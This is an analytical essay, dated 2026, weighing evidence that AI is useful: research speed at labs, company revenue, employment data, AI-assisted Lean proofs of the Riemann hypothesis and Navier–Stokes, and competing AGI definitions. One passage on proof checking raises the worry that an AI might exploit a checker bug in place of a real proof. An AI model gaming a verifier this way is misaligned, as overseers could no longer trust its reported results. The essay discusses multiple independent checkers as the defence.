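Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Under this model, researchers must work four to nine times as fast to make discoveries two to three times as fast with the same growth in computing power. New ideas also become harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace requires larger and larger gains in researchers' speed. Cotra roughly estimates that the gain needed at present is tenfold.

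That is close to what Anthropic's staff reported, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain and the poll was informal. The model also assumes that researchers can make up for scarce computing power fairly easily. If researchers' work and computing power were as hard to substitute for each other as AI and human effort seem to be in Demirer and colleagues' data, and had equal weights in the formula above, even infinitely fast researchers would raise the rate of discovery by only 26%. In that case, AI could not have caused most of a doubling just by speeding up the researchers.

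One of Anthropic's researchers described a way around part of the bottleneck, saying that people used to skip certain experiments because setup took a day or two, and now they try far more ideas. The gain depends on how many of the extra ideas are good and whether there is enough computing power to test them.

The amount of code engineers produce doesn't show whether research has sped up. In a LessWrong post, METR's Thomas Kwa considers what the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer at Anthropic implies for research. According to the discussion there, if engineers had spent half their time coding and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only have doubled their output of code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that people have changed how they use code, perhaps by testing many ideas they would once have dropped. If they find good ideas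 about as often as before, most of the extra code adds little to progress. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling.

METR's assessment is better evidence than any count of code that AI is useful inside a leading laboratory, because it measures what the researchers produced. But they produced a model, and the assessment measures it by test scores, mostly on tasks with clear answers. Kapoor and colleagues could accept every figure and still doubt that the newer models were improving as fast at open-ended research as on those tests.

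### AI companies' revenue

Sales show whether people outside the laboratories are willing to pay for AI. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. In early 2026, it was growing at an annualised rate of eight times. By July, the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion.

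Part of the acceleration comes from adding together companies that grow at different speeds. Todd puts OpenAI's growth at threefold to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at about tenfold. Suppose one company starts with $8 billion in revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.2-fold in the second and 6.8-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

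Revenue shows that customers expect the tools to be worth at least their price, but they may be wrong, especially when they first try them, and a firm may buy AI mainly because its competitors have. Renewals are better evidence because the customer has had time to learn whether the tools are worth it. But even long use doesn't prove a gain in output, since developers in the 2025 trial kept using tools that had slowed them down.

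A common objection to using an AI company's sales as evidence of its product's value is that investors cover part of the cost. If the company charges $50 for a service that costs $80 to provide, people may be buying it more for the discount than for the product. That is a good reason to doubt that the business can last at those prices, but not to think the service is worth less than $50 to its buyers.

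The discount doesn't necessarily inflate revenue either. At $50 each, 100 customers bring in $5,000. At the full price of $80, revenue would rise to $5,600 if 70 of them stayed, but fall to $4,000 if only 50 did. So we would need to see what customers do when prices rise to know how much of the demand depends on low prices. Todd thinks prices are more likely to be below AI's value to its users than above it, because companies face fierce competition from open-source models. If so, revenue understates how useful AI is.

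### Jobs and productivity

AI's effects are much less visible in national figures. By October 2026, Todd had found no large effects on GDP or employment. The best available figures for firms come from Chen and Stratton, who put upper limits of 12% on the gain in output and 2.9% on the fall in total employment after firms adopted coding agents.

The Stanford study that found a 19% relative fall in employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations doesn't necessarily contradict them. A firm can keep its total headcount steady while hiring fewer beginners. Chen and Stratton's method would also miss any change that affected adopters and other firms equally, for instance if the whole industry hired fewer graduates because managers expected AI to replace them.

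Employment is a poor measure of how useful AI is. If AI makes programmers more productive, firms may need fewer of them to write the same software, or may hire more because software has become cheaper and customers want more of it. The number of radiologists grew while software for reading scans improved. Layoffs that executives attribute to AI are also weak evidence, because executives whose sales are poor have a reason to blame AI instead.

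Output per hour of work is closer to what we want to know, but other things affect it too. AI can also raise GDP before anyone has found it useful, because building a data centre counts as output in the year it is built. An increase in GDP would be better evidence that AI is useful if it came from the industries that use AI rather than from construction.

People who think AI is already very useful reply that the amounts are still too small to show up in national statistics. Revenue of $100 billion a year is less than a tenth of one per cent of world output, which is more than $100 trillion. Even if AI were worth four times its price to customers, the total would be under half a per cent of world output, and ordinary ups and downs could easily hide that over two or three years. The proven gains also come from a small part of the economy, in settings such as software development that McElheran,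 Yang and colleagues (2026) describe as narrow.

History also supports the reply. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor from the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to rebuild their factories around them. A firm that is reorganising pays for the new technology and its staff's time before it gets much extra output, so its measured productivity may fall at first.

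Slow adoption is a good explanation for the lack of an effect in 2026, but the same explanation could be given for a technology that never paid off. It becomes less convincing with time, and it is less convincing for firms than for countries. A firm that has used coding agents for three years has had time to change how it reviews code, and its output can be measured directly, even if national averages haven't moved. If agents are far better in 2028 than they were in 2025, and firms like those in Chen and Stratton's data still finish no more software, slow adoption will be a much weaker explanation.

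## Mathematics: a claim that became settled

Mathematicians took about thirteen months to settle the claim that AI can solve important open problems in their subject, while learning how AI affects firms' output may take years. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that AI had solved such problems, then had to retract the announcement. By the end of November 2026 an AI had helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, and strangers had checked the proof on their own computers.

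### Ten problems that weren't open

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems when he died in 1996. Another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, tracks them on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site lists a problem as open when he doesn't know of a paper that solves it, and GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know of. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the announcement embarrassing, and Weil deleted it. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicised the results, conceded that the model had only found solutions in the literature. He argued that this was still valuable because such searches are hard.

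Bubeck had a point, but finding a forgotten proof is a different ability from inventing one. The mathematics in those papers was correct, and a proof-checking program would have accepted it. Weil's mistake was to call the problems "unsolved". He had relied on one man's knowledge of a very large literature as a proxy for whether they had been solved.

### The unit distance conjecture

The next important claim concerned a problem that specialists had worked on for eighty years. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A ten-by-ten square grid with neighbours one unit apart has 180 such pairs. If we shrink the grid so that a chess knight's move has length one, it has 288. With larger grids and better-chosen distances, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and that for any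 fixed power of n above 1, such as n^1.01, the number of pairs would stay below that power once n was large enough.

Disproving this required showing that, as n grows, arrangements keep reaching n raised to some fixed power above 1. The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model did this in May 2026 and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Weil's claim had failed because earlier solutions existed, but specialists would have known of any earlier solution to this problem.

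Nine expert readers are a good check on one proof, but AI soon produced far more proofs than experts could read. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Having nine experts review each paper would have required about 6,500 reports. According to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error. About 45% of the 722 papers came with a formal proof, but none of the retracted ones did.

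### How a computer checks a proof

Most of these formal proofs are in Lean, a programming language in which people and AIs write mathematics as code. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean relies on a small trusted program, the kernel, which must check every proof. The kernel confirms that each step follows, by a rule of logic, from earlier steps, definitions or axioms, which are statements Lean accepts without proof. If one step out of a million fails, the whole proof fails. A reader doesn't have to trust the author or know how they found the argument.

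But the kernel doesn't check whether a theorem means what its author says it means. The Riemann hypothesis is about where the zeta function equals zero. If a careless author defined that function so that it never equalled zero, the formal statement would be trivially true and the proof worthless. An author could also add the hypothesis itself as an axiom and prove it in one line. So people have to check that the formal statement matches the conjecture and that nobody has added an extra assumption. The blog post on Lean says that AI-written code needs these checks before anyone relies on it, and that in November nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's October papers.

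### The Riemann hypothesis

For numbers s greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s and so on, and a standard method extends it to complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If Riemann was right, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by less than √x × ln(x)/(8π) for every x above 2,657. For x equal to a trillion, the estimate would be off by at most about 1.1 million in a count of about 37.6 billion.

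On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It also covers the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. He published the argument only in Lean, as 175,187 files with about 17 million lines (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Reading it at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years.

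The day after the release, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof of the original hypothesis. Their statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), goes through four criteria from the blog post. The table lists the ways the proof could have failed and adds the question of extra axioms from Rubinstein's own check.

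| What could have gone wrong | What people did about it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement differs from Riemann's conjecture | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement |
| The code contains errors | Dozens of people compiled it without any |
| The code proves some other statement | Two independent tools matched its theorem to Mathlib's |
| The proof uses an extra assumption | Rubinstein found only Lean's three standard axioms |
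| The kernel has a bug | Several separately written checkers also accepted the proof |

The first row matters most, because no program can do that job. Alpöge didn't write the formal statement, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described in July 2025, sixteen months before his announcement. In words, the statement is that if s is a complex number other than 1, the zeta function is zero at s, and s isn't one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. A number theorist can read that in a minute, though checking the definition of the zeta function behind it takes longer. The statement therefore served as a resolution criterion that a program could apply.

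Lean's three standard axioms are principles that mathematicians use routinely. One allows a proof to choose an element from any collection that isn't empty. Nine days after Alpöge's release, the company Axiom Math extended his method to more functions. *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) shows why a reader should ask what a formal proof assumes. It takes three results from the literature as given and uses Lean only to check that its theorems follow from them. This is a respectable way to work, but a mistake in one of those three results could invalidate the new theorems without Lean detecting it.

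The last row of the table worried some people in 2026, who wondered whether an AI might exploit a bug in a proof checker instead of finding a real proof. AI had become very good at finding bugs in software, including proof checkers, and in August Lean's creator published two reports on kernel bugs. Breitner hasn't seen an AI try to exploit one without being told to. The usual protection is to run several checkers, written by different people in different languages, because a false proof would then have to pass all of them. One of these, nanoda, checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which Alpöge's results depend and found no errors.

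Breitner's own checker, con-leche, comes with a proof that its method can't accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof doesn't rule out faults in the software that runs con-leche, so Breitner also made a version in a second programming language.

Claude was involved in much of this checking. It wrote con-leche and its proof under Breitner's heavy supervision, and both Rubinstein and Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran their checks with Claude Code. If these had been the only checks, the evidence would be much less independent than it looks. But Lean's official kernel and nanoda also accepted the Riemann Hypothesis proof, and the scripts are public, so anyone who distrusts Claude can repeat the work without it.

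A later version of the proof also supports the verdict. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. It proves the same five theorems, and Rubinstein reported the next day that all six kernels he had tried accepted it.

Another event of 20 November shows how much less time it takes to check a proof by computer than to have an expert read it. In *Hurried Announcement*, Ravi Vakil (2026) posted a proposed proof of the generalised hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had used no AI. Brian Conrad, an expert whose judgement Vakil trusts, had been studying it closely for months, and it looked good so far. Vakil asked others to check it quickly. By late that evening, Sutherland's page showed that the whole of Alpöge's much longer proof compiled and that several checkers had accepted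 it. However, a person who has read a proof as closely as Conrad did usually knows why the theorem is true, and the computers couldn't provide that understanding.

### Navier–Stokes: the official question and the preferred one

An earlier result met a written criterion just as clearly, but experts disagreed about whether it was the right criterion. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move:

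∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p is its pressure and f is an outside force such as gravity. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that the equations give it infinite speed after a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each.

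OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced that an internal AI system had found a flow that blows up. The announcement came with a written proof and a formal one in Lean. The fluid starts at rest, and a vortex then stretches and spins faster as its core shrinks. The fluid's top speed has to grow roughly tenfold or more each time the time left before the blow-up shrinks by a factor of 100, yet its total energy stays finite.

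The flow needs an outside force, and the argument is about that force. Clay's official statement offers four versions of the problem, as The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reported. A solver can prove either of two versions in which smooth flows with no outside force never break down, or either of two in which a flow does break down under a force the solver may choose. OpenAI's system established both breakdown versions.

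Most experts had been thinking about a fluid with no outside force. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Luis Silvestre, who accepts that Clay's problem is settled but says "the most important problem is unsolved". Within ten days of the announcement, three mathematicians had posted *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026), a proof about flows of the kind OpenAI had used. By Howlett's account, it shows that these flows don't blow up without an outside force, so nobody can extend OpenAI's method to the version that most experts preferred.

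A different method might still work. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) mentions that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, have announced a blow-up with no outside force. If their proof is right, it answers the question Silvestre cared about.

OpenAI's own result has become more secure since September. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University first rewrote it as a readable account in two parts. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) states that they "claim no original mathematical contribution". Their simplified proof of 27 November replaces several stages of the original with shorter constructions. Few people could simplify a proof this way without understanding it, so their work is a useful check of a different kind from Lean's.

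Clay hasn't awarded the prize. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) of 11 September said the problem had "apparently been settled". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) of 4 December said Clay was still following how mathematicians' understanding of the work was developing. Clay's rules require both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding, and Clay sees taking its time as a virtue. OpenAI has said it won't claim the money. The missing prize hardly matters for the narrower question of whether AI can solve such problems, because a computer has checked the answer to the official question and specialists have rewritten it.

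### What forecasters had expected

Very few people expected this. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would first solve an open problem of this kind, such as a Millennium problem, in about 2054. OpenAI's system solved such a problem 21 months after the survey.

A median of 2054 leaves some room for an early success. Someone who assumed the same chance every year, and a 50% chance of success by 2054, would have put about 4% on success by September 2026. One event with a 4% chance doesn't prove bad judgement, but a second Millennium problem was solved ten weeks later, and by October, according to Todd, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Bad luck in forecasting is unlikely to explain all of that.

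Todd himself gave this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027, which gives him a Brier score of about 0.86, and he calls the forecast "woefully off". He hadn't expected FrontierMath scores to reach the top so fast. He had also thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. That was a sensible worry in 2025, when AI's best-known achievement in mathematics was a gold medal on olympiad problems that the examiners had already solved. The gap seems to have been much smaller than he thought it might be.

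Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who did predict such progress, in July 2025. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus had an excellent record on his own predictions for 2025, but he was evidently wrong about this.

People inside OpenAI were surprised as well. The company had set its system to work on all six remaining Millennium problems, and Noam Brown, a researcher there, said afterwards, "We didn't expect it to solve any." In this case the company learned what its unreleased model could do only by trying it, though outsiders often assume that companies already know.

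### Why this claim could be settled

Riemann made his conjecture in 1859, Erdős made his in 1946, and Charles Fefferman wrote Clay's official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem in 2000, all before the AI companies existed, so no company could have chosen the wording to suit its product. Nor could a company have trained a model on the answer, because nobody had one. How certain we can be of that depends on how hard people had looked. An obscure problem on Bloom's list might have a solution in an old journal, but a solution to the Riemann hypothesis would have made its author world famous.

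The claim was also easier to settle because it was about capability rather than reliability. OpenAI's effort in September solved only one of the six Millennium problems it attempted, but one was enough to show the capability. If the claim had been that AI reliably solves such problems, people would have argued about what counts as reliable.

Nobody had to agree on a threshold either, because a proof that is 99% complete does not establish the result. Amodei's 90% figure, by contrast, raised questions about which lines to count. Doubters also didn't have to trust Anthropic, because anyone could download Alpöge's files and even the longest checks took only hours. Readers of METR's report on Anthropic, however, have to trust conclusions drawn from evidence that the company redacted.

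The result was agreement from people with no reason to flatter AI companies. Seven specialists in formal proof wrote *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) before the Riemann proof. They fear that a rush to put all of mathematics into Lean would do lasting damage, yet they wrote that AI had already become "remarkably good at proving theorems". Clay, which is slow to award prizes, called the announcement and verification of Alpöge's proof "a moment of enormous historic significance". It is hard to find a reasoned case that such proofs are wrong, though some people will no doubt go on calling them unimportant or unoriginal.

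### How much the people did

A Lean file doesn't record who had which idea, so the checks can't show how much of the proof is Claude's. By his own account, Alpöge had prepared for this problem since he was a student. He chose to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting and steered the search towards the right version of the full problem. After that, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", he wrote, and used areas of mathematics in which he has little expertise. The evidence supports the claim that Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis with an exceptionally well-prepared mathematician, doing more than a calculator would but not working on its own. It is unknown whether an ordinary graduate student with the same model would have succeeded.

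The Navier–Stokes result involved less help during the work itself. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 agents. The agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17, according to OpenAI's account in Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The computing cost millions of dollars.

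But people had already developed the approach. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa worked out how to trigger a blow-up with a carefully built force. Buckmaster and Alpöge, with help from AI, used this approach to produce a blow-up in the equations for a frictionless fluid. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Buckmaster says information about his and Alpöge's work had reached the company by then, and he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the drafts he had put into its coding tool.

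OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, but it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. Bubeck denies that the pair's work influenced the result (Howlett, 2026, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). The dispute affects who deserves credit and, to some extent, how original the AI was, but the theorem is true regardless of who thought of the method.

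### Work that no program can check

A model can run Lean as often as necessary to check a proof. A doctor choosing a treatment or a manager planning a reorganisation has no comparable test, and may wait years to learn whether the choice was good.

Explaining the Riemann proof to people is a task of this sort, and the results have been much poorer. Alpöge and Claude produced a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge held back because he considered it unreadable. Rubinstein has used Claude and two other AI systems to write a guide for human readers. Its second draft, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements, none of which it proves outright. Clay expects that the route to a proper human understanding "will undoubtedly be arduous".

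These are early drafts, and the argument may be very hard to explain. Lei and Ren, who are experts in the equations, took until late November to simplify a proof released in early September. Still, within a few weeks the same AI had produced a proof that satisfied every checker and an explanation that its own co-author wouldn't publish. METR found a similar difference between tasks a program could mark and the evaluations it asked models to design. Success on the Riemann hypothesis is therefore strong evidence about work a program can mark, but only weak evidence about work people have to judge.

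## General intelligence: a claim that its own wording keeps open

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has never had one agreed meaning, so two people can agree about everything a model can and can't do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, has meant the same thing since 1859, so mathematicians can settle whether someone has proved it by checking the proof.

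Little of the argument over whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is AGI concerns what the model can do. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, who told reporters before the launch that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* says that AGI is here, by criteria the firm wrote in August 2025. It also quotes critics who saw an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

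### The definitions and their tests

Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of general intelligence, ranging from doing paid work to transforming the economy. The table shows three of them, plus one based on learning.

| What an AGI must do | How to test it | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Match a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities | Adapt the tests psychologists give to people | GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57% |
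| Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Compare it with workers in many occupations | No agreed list of occupations or standard of quality |
| Match the best professionals at virtually all mental tasks | Compare it with leading experts in every field | Strong evidence in mathematics, much less elsewhere |
| Learn unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people | Give it puzzles or games it hasn't prepared for | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the setup |

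Two people who wrote the ten-ability definition said in AI Frontiers that GPT-5 was roughly halfway to AGI. The model did well on the abilities that rely most on knowledge and very badly at storing long-term memories. The definition in OpenAI's charter is based on paid work rather than mental abilities. An employer may replace a worker with a machine because the machine is cheaper rather than more intelligent, and a mental ability that nobody pays for doesn't count under this definition.

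The last definition comes from François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the game levels. It scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when software also preserved its reasoning between requests. Someone who counts that software as part of Astra could say Astra learns these games as well as people do.

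Results differ in other games. Epoch AI had three earlier models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) play a card game, taking their own notes over ten playthroughs. Researchers then gave the models all the advice an experienced player could think of. The advice helped them complete only 2 to 3.5 more of the 21 objectives, and they remained far below the human expert's 20.

Small changes in a definition can move forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Such machines should be able to do every job, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from how the researchers read the questions.

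### A framework for judging definitions

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, doesn't propose another definition of AGI. The paper, which appeared in June, asks whether a definition would let independent judges reach a verdict. It scores each one as high, partial or low on five criteria:

- **Test:** competent people could run a test and agree on the result.
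- **Breadth:** the definition fixes a wide range of tasks in advance, or requires success on unfamiliar ones.
- **Autonomy:** it states whether the system must set its own goals.
- **Comparison:** it specifies whom or what the system has to match.
- **Stability:** the same rule keeps the same meaning over time.

| Type of definition | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
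| Beats people at many mental tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Does most paid work | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Reaches a level on Google DeepMind's scale | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Matches an educated adult's whole mental profile | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learns new skills efficiently | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

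Aguilera Briones also examines the view that nobody should fix a single definition, because the choice depends on what people value. This view scores low on the test criterion and gets no scores on the others, because it offers no threshold to judge.

The next step in the framework is to identify who wrote each definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who can change the rule. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft shows why this matters. According to public accounts, OpenAI alone could at first decide whether it had reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies agreed that Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI and that an independent panel would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones.

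Aguilera Briones applies the framework to the claim that current models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. The claim can hold under the loosest definition if everyone accepts the choice of tasks. It is false under the ten-ability definition, which requires an AGI to match a well-educated adult in every area. Because both definitions use the words "well-educated adult", someone can easily argue for the loose standard while seeming to have met the strict one.

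The scores are less convincing than this analysis. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other judges would agree. The loosest definition also scores low partly because Aguilera Briones assembled it from common phrases, without a fixed set of tasks, while the other rows score published definitions. A definition of the same type that listed its tasks in advance would score much higher.

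Some of the evidence was also out of date. The paper cites the top score on ARC-AGI-2 in a 2025 contest, 24%, as evidence that AI fails the test of learning. Sarma and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored roughly 85% by 20 February 2026, four months before the paper. Aguilera Briones does limit the verdicts to evidence from 2024 and 2025, but judging whether AI passes now requires the later scores.

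### Metaculus's two questions

Two Metaculus questions set detailed conditions for AGI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) covers a "weakly general" system, and a companion question covers a "general" one. Each has four conditions, and a single unified system must meet all of them.

| Question | Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Pass a Turing test (convince judges that it is human) of the type that would win the Loebner silver prize | Reported for GPT-4.5, but disputable |
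| Weak | Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd questions, which ask what a pronoun refers to | Reported for GPT-3 |
| Weak | Reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Reported for GPT-4 |
| Weak | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Reported as outstanding |
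| Strong | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it | No clear demonstration |
| Strong | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions | No clear demonstration |
| Strong | Average at least 90% on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | Probably met |
| Strong | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming test, with its first answer | Probably within reach |

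The reports on the weak question come from a count by Ethan Mollick, a business professor, in Blockchain News' *Metacalculus Bet Update*. The article warns that independent confirmation varies. Mollick credits three different models, but the question requires one system to do everything. Newer models can probably do what GPT-3 and GPT-4 did, but somebody still has to show it.

The Turing test is harder to settle. Traders on *AGI When?*, a page on the prediction market site Manifold, noted that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but in conversations of only five minutes. Metaculus resolved its question about another Turing test, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), as "Ambiguous". A very capable model might fail either test because its company has trained it to refuse certain requests, and a refusal would reveal that it is an AI.

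The strong question requires an average of 90% on MMLU, which should be easy for current models, since GPT-4 already averaged 86.4% in 2023. But copies of the rules differ. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* also requires at least 75% in every subject, while Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, which preserves the wording of February 2026, requires only the average. A system that scored 95% in 56 subjects and 60% in the remaining one would meet only Longterm Wiki's version of the requirement.

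The model Ferrari is probably the furthest from being built. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes a May 2026 experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 controlled a robot by itself and completed all but one of its tasks in under ten minutes. People working with an AI model had needed 181 minutes. But Claude couldn't put a ball back where it had started, and building a model car requires much finer handling.

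In early 2020, forecasters expected the weak system around 2050. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that they later moved the date to January 2026, which has now passed. In October 2025 the forecast was 17 October 2027. In the second half of 2026 it had moved only six weeks earlier, to 3 September 2027, and Metaculus gave a middle range from September 2026 to November 2029.

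Over roughly the same period, the forecast for the strong system moved more than three years earlier, from June 2033 to 15 April 2030 (Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*). The weak forecast may have moved so little because its date depends as much on someone bothering to run an old Atari game and an unusual Turing test as on progress in AI.

A credible statement from the developer or a majority vote of a three-person committee can also resolve the strong question. Brockman's remark about an "AGI era" doesn't qualify as such a statement because he didn't say that Astra met the four conditions.

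### Minimal AGI and the physics of 1911

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a more modest term, "Minimal AGI", for an AI that can do the kinds of mental tasks people typically can. On 25 November 2026, he put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional estimate, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

Reaching Minimal AGI would show that AI has every ordinary mental ability, but not that it can replace leading experts or do manual work. The standard is modest but could be hard to meet, because even a model that helps prove the Riemann hypothesis would fail if it couldn't learn a card game that most adults can learn. To settle the forecast, judges would have to agree on a list of tasks and on how well a typical person does each one.

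Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, thinks a system should have the full range of human mental abilities to count as AGI. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*, from October 2026, he has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915.

The result would be unusually easy to judge, because physicists could check whether the system's equations match Einstein's and explain the small drift in Mercury's orbit, 43 arcseconds per century, that astronomers already knew about but couldn't explain. A pass would be very strong evidence that AI can invent a deep scientific theory, provided that no later physics had slipped into the training data through a misdated book or a modern preface. The researchers would also have to avoid giving hints, since asking for a theory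 in which gravity is the curvature of spacetime would reveal the central idea.

A pass still wouldn't show that the system could manage a project or learn a new job. A failure would show even less, because almost no human physicist of 1911 could have passed. The system might also fail for lack of training data, since far less text survives from before 1911 than current models learn from.

### Whether the sceptics moved the standard

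People who think AGI has arrived often complain that sceptics dismiss each test once AI passes it. *AGI is Here*, a post written about two weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, lists what its author would have expected of AGI in 2018, including novel reasoning, making plans and achieving goals. It argues that the new models qualify. Forrester accuses Gary Marcus of helping to write the ten-ability definition and then switching to ten different requirements in a bet. Forrester thinks several of those requirements describe superintelligence.

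The forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* relied partly on AI's poor results on the ARC-AGI-2 test. It also complained of slow progress and of basic errors, such as failing to see that an event in 2025 couldn't have caused one in 2024. By the second half of 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the year's best ARC-AGI-2 score to be 96.5%. A sceptic who treated low scores as evidence against AGI should count high ones as evidence for it, even if other objections remain.

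Sceptics reply that when AI systems passed the tests, this showed that the tests were poor proxies for general intelligence. A teenager who does well in SAT mathematics can almost certainly learn a card game in an evening, because these abilities tend to go together in people. An AI may have one without the other, so its high score may be evidence of a much narrower ability. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) argues that the traditional Turing test can't reliably detect AGI and proposes a new version.

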